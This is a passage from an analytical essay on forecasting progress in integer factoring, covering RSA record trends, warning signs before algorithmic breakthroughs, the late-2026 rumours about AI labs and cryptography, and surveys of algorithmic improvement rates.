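The table compares the line with later records. A negative number in the last column means that the record came before the line's date.

| Number | Digits | Date on Brent's line | Actual date | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 174 | 2002.5 | December 2003 | 1.4 |
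| RSA-200 | 200 | 2006.0 | May 2005 | −0.7 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2010.0 | December 2009 | 0.0 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 2010.9 | December 2019 | 9.0 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2012.0 | February 2020 | 8.2 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 2013.1 | 3 September 2026 | 13.6 |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 2014.2 | 19 September 2026 | 12.5 |
| any 1,024-bit number | 309 | 2018.1 | not yet | over 8 |

Brent's line gives about 407 digits for September 2026, compared with the actual 270. A straight line through the records from 1988 to 2009 gives 330, so Brent's line did worse after 2009 despite having more theory behind it. Brent's line curves upwards when plotted in digits, because each extra digit adds proportionally less work to a longer number. The curve is correct, but it magnifies the error if the available computing grows more slowly than before.

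The theory also applies to only the last few points Brent fitted, because records before 1996 came from older algorithms, for which the square root of D would be the natural choice. The cube root fits the whole period partly because new algorithms kept raising the record.

Brent knew of this weakness. He calculated that Moore's law alone would add three to four digits a year, while his line implied six to seven in the near future. The difference had to come from better algorithms or more machines. He thought recent algorithmic gains were "unlikely to be repeated", but added that such gains are very hard to predict.

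The lower rate did badly at first and well later. Starting from RSA-155 in August 1999, it gives 186 to 196 digits for December 2009, when the record was 232. For September 2026 it gives 236 to 263 digits, and the upper end is only 7 digits short of RSA-896. But its assumptions were wrong for both periods. Before 2009 teams used far more machines than it assumed, and afterwards they used less computing than Moore's law would have allowed.

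Brent also forecast the size of the largest prime factors found by the elliptic curve method. The method's running time depends on the square root of the factor's length, so he fitted a line to the square root of the number of digits and predicted a 70-digit factor for 2010. According to LORIA, the record went from 68 digits to 73 in March 2010. This forecast, too, worked for at least a decade, though the record reached 83 digits in September 2013, more than three years ahead of the line.

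### Why the record slowed after 2009

For Brent's line to hold, the work that teams can do must grow about 2.3 or 2.4 times a year, counting better software as extra work. Doubling every 18 months gives only 1.6 times a year. From RSA-768 to RSA-896, the work that the formula implies grew about 1.25 times a year. With the same software and the same number of machines, Moore's law would have been enough to reach 1,024 bits in about 2025.

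The lack of a new algorithm can't be the whole explanation. An algorithm with a better growth rate would have helped after 2009, but teams had already been using the number field sieve for every record since 1996. Software also kept improving, and it contributed more to RSA-240 than to RSA-768.

Processor cores became less than twice as fast in the ten years between the factorizations of RSA-768 and RSA-240, whereas Moore's law in Odlyzko's form implies a hundredfold gain. Buyers could also get more cores for the same money, so computing power per dollar grew by more than the speed of each core.

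The clearest change was in the computing used per record, which grew 27-fold between RSA-200 and RSA-768 and then almost stopped growing. The RSA contest was over by then, and the team that factored RSA-768 was too late for a $50,000 prize, according to Scientific American. The prize money probably mattered little, since RSA-768's core-years would cost almost $900,000 at five cents per core-hour. But the contest had given rival teams a shared list of targets and publicity for reaching them.

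There were also fewer rival teams. LORIA's list of record-setters has a team including Jens Franke and Thorsten Kleinjung in 2003, a team including Aoki in early May 2005, and Franke and Kleinjung again a week later. Franke, Kleinjung and Aoki then all worked on RSA-768 in the same group of 13. The next two records came from a single team of six, three of whom had been in that group. No other team announced a record beyond RSA-768 in the 2010s.

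Records for other kinds of factoring slowed at about the same time. The record for the special number field sieve rose from 274 digits in January 2006 to 313 in May 2007, but only to 320 in August 2012. LORIA's list, which runs to at least February 2020, has no later record for it, and none for the elliptic curve method after 2013. These algorithms stalled within a few years of each other, which suggests a shared cause, such as less interest or slower improvement in processors. This is only modest evidence, because LORIA's list may be missing some results.

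In 2017, AI Impacts had the impression that effort had been steady, which was reasonable for the two decades up to 2009 but not for the years after. The records of September 2026 also suggest that effort was the main cause, because two engineers with idle graphics processors and an existing algorithm added 20 digits, more than specialists had added in the decade after RSA-768.

### Forecasts for 1,024-bit numbers

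Many websites and devices once used 1,024-bit keys, so several people forecast how long these would last.

| Made in | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | sufficient for long-term secrets through 2002 | no public factorization by then |
| 1995 | within reach of a secret effort in 2004 | no public case |
| 2000 | first factorization in 2018, on Brent's line | at least 8 years early |
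| 2000 | secure for at least 15 years, in Brent's judgement | no public factorization by then |
| 2007 | the "next hurdle" | 768 bits came next, in 2009 |

The 1992 forecast came from a European security workshop, and Schneier quotes its participants as urging caution about it. Odlyzko's forecast is hard to score because the public might never hear of a successful secret effort. Forecasts that a key would last a minimum number of years did well here, but slow progress can't prove them wrong, so a keyholder who relied on one could still have used a longer key than necessary.

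The 2007 forecast appeared in Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption*, which reported that researchers had factored a special number of more than 1,024 bits. Researchers told the magazine that 1,024-bit RSA keys were next. This did not follow, because RSA keys use general numbers. Odlyzko's tables give 3 × 10⁷ MIP-years for factoring a special 1,024-bit number and 3 × 10¹¹ for a general one, which is 10,000 times as much.

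If the record keeps growing at 2.3 digits a year, its average rate since 2009, it will reach 1,024 bits in about 2043, but the cost of the computation suggests it could happen much sooner. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896 by the formula, or roughly 900 GPU-years. That would cost about $28 million at $3.50 per GPU-hour and take 2,048 graphics processors a little over five months. Xakep's estimate for ordinary processors is broadly consistent with this. The main obstacle is probably finding someone to fund the work, although extrapolating across 39 digits is risky and the linear algebra may be harder to run at that size.

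### What a trend line can warn of

A trend line can give years of warning if the causes of past progress continue. Brent's trend line from 2000 correctly implied that 768-bit keys would be unsafe by about 2010, which gave their owners almost ten years' notice. Some manufacturers kept using such keys even after a 768-bit number had been factored. In 2018 Boudot and colleagues bought a network switch, listed at $2,000, whose default key still had 768 bits.

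Cost estimates can show that a factorization is feasible before anyone publishes it. In 1995 Odlyzko said that people could already factor 512-bit numbers with existing computers if they found enough volunteers. A team did so publicly in 1999. Since 2009, forecasts have put costs too high and dates too early. Boudot and colleagues found that factoring RSA-240 was "significantly less expensive than anticipated" from earlier records, yet trend lines had predicted it about nine years too early. Someone worried about a well-funded attacker needs the cost forecast, because such an attacker won't wait for someone else to factor a number of the same size publicly.

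The trend in record sizes can't show whether someone is about to find a better factoring algorithm, and such an algorithm could make much larger numbers factorable without running in polynomial time. Samuel Neves pointed out, in the message Odlyzko replied to in 2010, that lowering the constant 1.92 in L[1/3, 1.92] to about 1.2 would make a 2,048-bit number roughly as easy to factor as a 768-bit one. Brent said in 2000 that his estimate for 1,024-bit keys did not cover a completely new algorithm or a practical quantum computer.

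Forecasts of when RSA-2048 will be factored differ by decades, even when they assume no new algorithm. Brent's line gives 2041. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. If the work that teams can do doubles every year, as it roughly did from 1988 to 2009, factoring it would take 35 years, until about 2061. At the growth rate since 2009, it would take 110 years. The forecasts differ almost entirely because they make different assumptions about future effort, hardware and software, and the record of sizes factored so far isn't enough to show which assumptions are right.

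## Signs that come before a large gain

Trend lines can't warn of a new factoring algorithm, so any warning has to come from other evidence. Some sign was public for months or years before most large gains in factoring and related problems, but similar signs have often led to nothing. In late November 2026, rumours spread for six days that an AI company could factor large numbers quickly. The result Anthropic then published was a theoretical quantum attack on a different problem.

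### What counts as a warning

A warning is evidence, available before a large gain, that should have raised an observer's probability of it. How much it should have done so depends on how often the same evidence appears when no gain is coming:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if a gain is coming ÷ chance of the sign if none is)

In *NSA*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) gave about a 1% chance that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, secretly had a big advance in factoring. Someone who starts from 1% and hears a rumour should raise the probability to about 9% if the rumour is ten times as likely when the advance exists, but only to about 2% if it is twice as likely.

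An observer can miss a gain that comes without a sign, or raise a false alarm over a sign that no gain follows. For people who rely on RSA, a missed gain could expose years of stored messages. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and makes the next warning less believable. Anyone who reacts to weaker signs will miss fewer gains but raise more false alarms.

### Four kinds of sign

Some gains begin as a published idea that nobody has implemented. Shor's quantum factoring algorithm has been in that state since 1994, and the idea behind the RSA signature forgery of September 2026 had been public since 2007. A published idea shows what might fail but gives little information about when.

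People can also know that a result is affordable before anyone pays for it. Factoring a 1,024-bit number is probably in this position now, at a cost of roughly $28 million. The method already exists, so when it happens depends mostly on when someone funds the work.

A partial attack on a related case is harder to interpret, because specialists have to judge whether the weakness it reveals extends to the version of the problem that people use.

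A final sign is rumours from insiders, which tend to come only days or weeks before a result. Outsiders can't check them, but they are sometimes right. Valsorda, in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, says rumours of progress towards code-breaking quantum computers had circulated for a while before two public results arrived within a week in spring 2026. He publicly changed his position on how urgent it was to replace current encryption only after those results.

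### How long the signs were public

The table applies these categories to five cases from earlier sections.

| Case | First public sign | Large gain | Interval | Kind of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number field sieve | 1990, factorization of 2⁵¹² + 1 | April 1996, first size record | 6 years | idea not yet implemented for general numbers |
| RSA-260 | February 2020, cost of RSA-250 | 3 September 2026, factorization | 6.5 years | affordable but not paid for |
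| Small-characteristic discrete logarithms | February 2013, *a* lowered from 1/3 to 1/4 | June 2013, quasi-polynomial algorithm | 4 months | partial attack |
| SIDH | 2016, attacks on systems that reused keys | 30 July 2022, full break | 6 years | partial attack |
| Quantum factoring | 1994, Shor's algorithm | no large enough machine yet | 32 years so far | idea not yet implemented |

Most of these intervals depend on the starting point chosen, and the one for the number field sieve could be anywhere from three to eight years. RSA-260 also had a later sign, since programmers were already publishing sieves for graphics processors in the first half of 2026.

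The February 2013 record for discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields was about 18 years ahead of its trend, and there seems to have been little specific warning of it. A much larger gain followed in June. People who used those fields therefore had four months between the two gains, which is hardly enough time to replace an encryption system.

SIDH shows that a long warning can be of little use. For six years, researchers found partial attacks on the part of the scheme that the full break later exploited. NIST still advanced SIKE, the version of SIDH in its competition, to another round less than a month before that break.

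### Why signs look clearer afterwards

Anyone who searches backwards from a known gain will nearly always find a sign. For example, one could say that Coppersmith's 1984 algorithm gave 29 years of warning before the 2013 gain in small-characteristic discrete logarithms, but nobody in 1990 could have used it to predict that gain.

Thomé called the factorization of RSA-260 "certainly feasible" only after Lu had posted the factor, though he added, according to Scientific American, that it was "not exactly low-hanging fruit". The table instead dates the sign to February 2020, when the published cost of RSA-250 allowed anyone to estimate that RSA-260 was feasible and would cost roughly $3 million with the software of the time. That estimate could not be used to predict when RSA-260 would be factored, and someone who expected a record within two years would have been wrong.

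A fairer test counts every sign of a given kind, including those that led to nothing. The 2013 discrete-logarithm results were a partial attack on a problem related to factoring, since both problems had algorithms with *a* = 1/3. They were a correct sign for discrete logarithms but have so far been a false alarm for factoring, where no public algorithm for ordinary computers has made the same improvement more than thirteen years later.

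Announced breakthroughs have a worse record. In *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer*, Schneier (2023) says cryptographers receive several a year from people outside the field, and the smart bet is that a new technique won't work. He was discussing a Chinese group's suggestion that 372 qubits might threaten RSA-2048. According to Dark Reading's *Quantum Decryption Breakthrough?*, the group had tested its method on a smaller problem with 10 qubits, and Aaronson's review began "No. Just No." In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) reports that reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw in a quantum attack on lattice problems that a researcher had proposed that year.

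Some false alarms rest on even less evidence. U.Today's *Legendary Hacker Jokes That None of Your Crypto Assets Are 'Safe'* (2025) covers a claim, probably a joke, that OpenAI's o3 model had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Nearly two years later, people were seriously making the same claim about newer models.

### The rumours of November 2026

By that autumn there were better reasons to take such a claim seriously. OpenAI had released a batch of proofs of long-open problems, and other AI results followed every few weeks. Aaronson (2026), of the University of Texas at Austin, says in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that a startup using an internal Claude model told him several weeks before the announcement that it had proved one of his conjectures. He says he kept the result secret until then.

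Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic privately sent drafts of its new cryptography papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The public learned about this two weeks later.

On Tuesday 24 November, Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. He said he didn't know how far to believe them, and that the story might have changed in the retelling. He later struck out the comment and, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA*, asked people not to cite it as confirmation.

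On Wednesday he went further, writing that he was "virtually certain", from several sources he trusted, that the companies were holding one or more "bombshells" for cryptography. He was much less sure what they were. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) adds that in a later note he said the thing he was nearly certain of fell far short of fast factoring. Google posted its Cogentic factoring paper the same day, so real news about factoring and AI was circulating alongside the rumour. The algorithm claimed in that paper is useless at practical sizes.

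By Thursday there were more rumours. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reports that Charles Guillemet of Ledger had heard of three possible breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a lattice problem used in encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

On Friday 27 November, in a humorous post about a phone call from a financial journalist, Aaronson said he now had specific information that the companies would soon release a major advance in theoretical cryptanalysis (the study of how to break codes). He said it would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. He distinguished this from rumours of more dangerous breaks, about which he had no details. Infobae says he later updated the post to complain about exaggerated headlines on X.

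The claim became more specific on Saturday, but the evidence for it did not improve. Franz Bruckhoff, an app developer, posted a rumour that a leading AI lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the same day that it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate threat, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

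Early on Sunday, Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896, posted a link to a new Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members, who include well-known academic cryptographers, advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant the link as a hint. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a member of the group, called some of the speculation "flat out wrong".

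News of the work leaked on Monday 30 November, a few hours before Anthropic published it late that day. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, had posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can practically run in reverse, so he could later prove that he had known the title. According to Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess titles until one produced the same hash. Infobae reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer in Paris, had also said that he had seen the result and that it was very significant but unrelated to RSA.

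### What Anthropic published

The main paper concerns the problems behind two of NIST's newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards rest on learning with errors, in which the solver gets many linear equations in the same unknown whole numbers, but each answer contains a small random error. School algebra would find the unknowns if there were no errors, but nobody knows a fast method that works with them. The standards keep keys short by building the equations from polynomials, which gives the equations extra structure.

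Anthropic's quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm exploits that structure. If the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. Aaronson concludes that, if the result is correct, no one can still call these structured problems hard for quantum computers in theory.

At the key sizes people use, the algorithm is far slower than previously known attacks. The review group estimated that it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so quantum computers would make RSA useless long before one could run the algorithm.

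Root.cz reports that the result's main claims come with a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean 4, but the review group has made only a first assessment. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether improvements could ever threaten the actual standards. According to Free Press Journal, Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, said such findings are hard to verify because the machines they need don't exist.

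### How good the warning was

The table compares the main claims with what was public by early December.

| Date | Claim | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | OpenAI, Anthropic or both have polynomial-time factoring | no public evidence |
| 25 November | the companies hold one or more cryptography "bombshells" | true of Anthropic, if a theoretical attack counts |
| 26 November | breaks of factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE | a theoretical quantum attack on Ring-LWE only |
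| 27 November | a theoretical advance is coming, with no imminent danger to deployed systems | correct |
| 28 November | an AI lab has cracked 2048-bit RSA | no public evidence |

Aaronson's Friday post correctly described the kind of result, its timing and its lack of immediate consequences, but it appeared only three days before the result was published. Guillemet's list named the right problem a day earlier, but it also named two others for which no result has appeared, and a reader on Thursday had no way to tell which of the three was correct.

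So far, the episode has been a false alarm about factoring. That doesn't prove that no company has such an algorithm, and Aaronson said on Friday that he had to take the more dangerous rumours seriously. No one has established where the factoring rumour came from, though it may have been a garbled account of the lattice paper or of Google's. According to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026), Guillemet passed on the rumours but then predicted that no attack run on ordinary computers would break RSA or elliptic curves at the sizes in use. Nothing published since has contradicted his prediction.

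The claims also became less reliable as they spread. Aaronson gave a separate level of confidence for each statement, but by Saturday people were repeating the least certain one as news that a particular key length had already been broken. Musk's reply added little evidence, because the few people he had heard it from may all have been repeating the same source. Ten reports that trace back to one rumour should change an observer's odds no more than the rumour alone would.

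People who acted on the rumour mostly did something sensible for a mistaken reason. Bruckhoff advised readers to move to post-quantum encryption, which often means ML-KEM, one of the standards Anthropic's paper was about. That advice is still sound, because the review group also recommends continuing the move. The group suggests using the highest security level an application can support and combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

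The British government said it would issue guidance on moving to post-quantum encryption, and the National Security Agency published an advisory on 2 December calling for an immediate transition. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the agency's call. Security specialists had been asking for the move for years, so the panic may have sped up a change that was already due. It is hard to say how much of the reaction was to the rumour about RSA and how much was to the paper.

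The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the AI companies' silence and called the affair "a clown show".

### How secrecy shortens public warning

The number field sieve gave years of warning because mathematicians developed it in public. If one company had developed it internally, the algorithm would have been just as good and taken just as long, but the public would have had no warning.

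Something close to this happened in July 2026 with HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Experts had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had survived two rounds of review before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a stronger attack. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, and that they withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public. Everyone except the designers, who had weeks to check the mathematics, learned of the problem less than a day before the withdrawal.

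Anthropic's HAWK announcement in July, four months before the November paper, was also a sign that AI models could find new attacks on lattice schemes. But the company published a second attack at the same time, on a version of the AES cipher with seven rounds of encryption instead of ten, and no break of full AES has followed. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality. At the time, it would have been hard to say which attack to worry about.

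Telling a few specialists first gives them time to check a result and repair what they can. A few weeks is enough for a scheme that nobody uses yet, like HAWK. Replacing RSA everywhere takes years, so a short private notice would help little if someone found a fast factoring algorithm. A longer notice would be hard to keep secret, because the title of Anthropic's paper leaked within two weeks.

Anthropic could probably have prevented much of the alarm by saying on 25 November that its result had nothing to do with RSA. But if a company denies every false rumour, people will take its refusal to comment on a true one as confirmation. Refusing to comment on any rumour avoids this, but it lets false ones spread.

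Researchers can also disclose a gain only in part. When Google lowered its estimate of the quantum computing resources needed to break elliptic-curve keys in spring 2026, it withheld the details of the attack and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm the claim without learning how the attack works. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compares this decision with that of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who worked out in 1940 how little uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof warns the public that an attack now takes fewer resources, but it doesn't help other researchers judge how much further the requirement could fall.

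Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of the review group, proposed a different remedy on 20 November, ten days before Anthropic's release. He asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models and to report the attacks that failed as well as those that worked. Reports of failure would help outsiders interpret a company's silence, because they currently can't tell whether it tried to factor large numbers and failed or succeeded and kept quiet.

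### Epoch AI's factoring challenge

Open tests let people prove a claim without explaining their method. Schneier says this was one reason for the RSA Factoring Challenge, since anyone who claims a breakthrough can be asked for the factors. The people who spread the rumour that a 2048-bit key had been broken had no factors to show. But people can't tell from a factored RSA number alone whether it took a better algorithm or a larger budget, as the two records of September 2026 showed.

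*Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*, a test from the AI research group Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, looks for better algorithms alone. It asks for a program that factors products of two primes, and the entrant may choose the sizes of the primes. The program has 30 minutes on one machine to factor up to 20 numbers, and it passes if it factors one of them fast enough.

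To score a success, the test divides the estimated time of the best known method on a single processor core by the time the program took. The result counts only if it is at least 160,000, which is the product of three allowances:

16 for the use of several cores × 10 for errors in the estimate × 1,000 for a real algorithmic gain

A program that used the full half hour would therefore have to do work that takes an ordinary core about nine years. Based on the computing time for RSA-240, that is roughly the work needed to factor a 195-digit number. Lu's tenfold saving on RSA-260 would fall far short of the threshold, as Epoch AI intended. Epoch AI lists the problem as unsolved.

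Epoch AI warns that the test could reject notable improvements, and simple calculations suggest that these could be very large. At 195 digits, the number field sieve is perhaps 25 to 120 times faster than the quadratic sieve, yet it would score zero if someone discovered it today and entered it against the quadratic sieve.

The test could even miss an algorithm that breaks RSA. An algorithm that factors an *n*-bit number in *n*⁶ operations could break a 2,048-bit key with about as much computation as it took to factor RSA-240. But in half an hour on 16 two-gigahertz cores, at one operation per cycle, it could factor numbers of only up to about 196 bits, or 59 digits. Existing programs factor numbers of that size almost immediately, so the algorithm would also score zero. An algorithm that took *n*⁴ operations would pass easily.

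Measuring how an algorithm's running time grows with input size, as well as its speed, would catch more of these cases. Going from 100 to 150 bits multiplies the work of the *n*⁶ algorithm by 11, while the quadratic sieve's formula predicts a factor of about 125. The comparison would take under ten minutes and reveal an unusual growth rate while the algorithm was still much slower than existing programs. The result would need checking at several sizes, because running times for such small numbers can be misleading.

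A company can keep an algorithm secret by not entering it in a test of this kind, but outsiders can give the problem to every new AI model that companies release and publish the results, including the failures. If a released model came close to solving it, the public would know that factoring was at risk and that companies with stronger unreleased models might already have gone further.

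## Other algorithmic problems and AI

Two surveys of many algorithmic problems seem to disagree about whether factoring is typical, mostly because they measured different things. Grace (2013) found relatively smooth progress in six areas of computing, including factoring. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied 113 groups of algorithms and found large gains with long waits between them, and little or no gain in about half the groups.

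### Benchmarks in six areas of computing

Grace looked for areas where improvement is easy to measure and gathered competition results, rating lists and published timings. Besides factoring, she covered Boolean satisfiability (SAT), chess and Go, physics simulation, operations research (planning and scheduling) and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Improvements tended to be incremental, and on the scale of years they formed a relatively smooth curve.

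| Area | Rate of improvement up to 2013 |
|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year |
| Chess programs | about 50 rating points a year for four decades |
| Go programs | about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades |
| Some mixed-integer programming solvers | speed roughly doubled each year |
| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

The chess and Go figures include the effect of faster computers, while the solver figures mostly don't.

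A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that there are none. Grace compared the fastest times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, a problem took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less a year, which is a little above the range in her summary. The reductions for individual problems were spread between zero and nearly 100%, and some problems took longer than before.

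João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected older timings that contain much larger steps. Solvers from 1994 failed to solve one problem in 3,000 seconds, but solvers from 1996 took only 0.21 seconds. Another problem was still infeasible in 1998 and took 2.9 seconds in 2001. Marques-Silva chose his examples to illustrate fast progress, and Grace could not tell what hardware he had used, so they are poor evidence of the typical rate, but they show that a single problem can go from infeasible to trivial in two or three years.

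Chess is the main exception to smooth progress in Grace's data. Programs improved steadily from the 1960s until about 2008, but on one rating list, two new versions of the program Rybka produced large rises in 2006 and 2008. Twelve other changes in the top-ranked program are hardly visible in the ratings. Some apparent gains also came from changes in testing. The Swedish list that AI Impacts used for its chess example moved to faster computers in 2008, which raised ratings by an average of 120 points, or more than two years of ordinary progress.

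Grace warns that her sample probably overstates typical rates of progress, because people write about problems that are improving quickly and easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. She trusts competitions more than retrospective comparisons, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how much solvers will improve.

### Textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this bias by taking their sample from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list, and included a family if it was considered important enough to discuss in a textbook. They considered only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer.

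A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time, so a program that ran an existing algorithm twice as fast would not count. In the sorting family, for example, bubble sort takes about n² operations to sort n items, while merge sort takes about n log n. Merge sort takes about 100 times fewer operations for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

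By this rule, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so progress in any one family has to come in steps. Sherry and Thompson describe the improvements as "large, but infrequent". In 14% of families, the average gain was more than 1,000% a year, typically because an exponential running time became polynomial.

How fast the other families improved depends on the size of the problem:

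| Items in the problem | Median family's gain a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Some can't improve further because their best algorithm is already optimal. Others may have attracted little attention or have become harder to improve. Sherry and Thompson could not say which explanation matters most.

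### Why the surveys disagree

Averaging over many problems can make sudden improvements look smooth. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 problems, and each becomes ten times faster to solve on a single day within a 20-year period. If those days are evenly spread, five problems improve each year, and the benchmark's average speed (the geometric mean) rises by a steady 12% a year, even though each problem improved in a single step. Grace's SAT figures are averages of this kind, while Sherry and Thompson plot each family separately.

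The surveys also date progress differently. Sherry and Thompson calculate the gain for a fixed problem size and assign it to the year of discovery, even if nobody could run a problem of that size yet. If they had plotted factoring this way for 250-digit numbers, the number field sieve would have produced a sudden gain of about 270-fold in the early 1990s. But nobody factored a number of that length until 2020, and the gain appeared only gradually in the size record.

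Their rule also excludes nearly all tuning. It would count the number field sieve but not the three- to fourfold software gain in the decade before RSA-240, the kind of improvement that makes up much of Grace's data. Sherry and Thompson did check whether better growth rates tend to come with more overhead. For the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the number of operations, including constant factors hardly changed the results. Google's Cogentic factoring algorithm, with its constant of 105, would be unusual by that standard.

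The surveys are therefore compatible. Grace's curves are a rough guide to average performance across many tasks, but Sherry and Thompson's survey is more relevant to someone whose security depends on a single problem, because that problem may have no gain for decades and then a very large one.

### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested the effects of software and hardware separately. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

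| Solvers | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| New, average of three | 94 | 191 |
| Old, at least one of three | 87 | 124 |
| New, at least one of three | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new computer. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. This agrees with the upper end of Grace's estimate, which is that algorithms contribute as much as hardware.

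The experiment also shows why it is hard to divide credit between hardware and software. On average, better hardware alone increased the number of problems solved by 27 and better software alone by 41, but together they increased it by 138. This may be partly because programmers design solvers for the machines they have. The best solver on the 2019 computer solved 195 problems there but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other new solvers.

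Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result. They chose a benchmark that both generations could handle. People had often used it to tune solvers, which probably favours the newer programs. They also had to leave out some good older solvers because the source code was lost or the program no longer ran.

The earlier change of method in SAT was large too. In the late 1990s, solvers began to learn from each dead end by recording a rule that kept them from repeating it. Fichte and colleagues also used the 2019 computer to test textbook solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. His best solver with learning solved 104 problems, compared with 45 for his best solver without it.

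A similar comparison exists for mathematical programming, where solvers choose quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to get the best total within given limits. In mixed-integer problems, some quantities must be whole numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Koch and others (2022) that compared solvers from 2020 with solvers from around 2001. Like the SAT experiment, the study compares two periods about twenty years apart, so it can measure the total gain but can't show whether progress was smooth.

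Commercial solvers have a more continuous record, since people can run successive releases on the same hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes their gains as steady over 21 years and faster than Moore's law. It attributes part of the smoothness to averaging over many problems of different difficulty. The chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers, designed the benchmark and did the analysis, so he had a reason to show large gains. However, a limit on search time made the older solvers look better than they were, which reduced the measured gains.

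### The argument from algorithms to AI

Grace collected her data partly to learn how AI might progress. The argument from cases like these can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Performance on well-studied algorithmic problems usually improves smoothly.
2. Building more capable AI is a problem of this kind.
3. So AI performance will probably improve without a large jump.

A new algorithm can turn an exponential running time into a polynomial one, which is an obvious objection to the first premise. The usual reply is that such jumps are rare for problems people already care about, at the sizes they work with. Researchers find a reasonable algorithm soon after they take a problem seriously, and later progress is slower. Optimal binary search trees, a way of arranging data for quick lookup, are a good example. In 1971 Knuth reduced the obvious exponential method to about n³ operations,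 and other researchers reduced that to n log n in the same year. Researchers have found no better exact method since, so the huge gain came before there was any trend to break.

The first premise tends to be true but has exceptions. For example, the record for discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields jumped in 2013 after decades of study. The premise is also about performance, not ideas. Someone can have a new idea in a day, but turning it into better performance takes money, programming and often more ideas. The number field sieve took about eight years to go from an idea to a size record.

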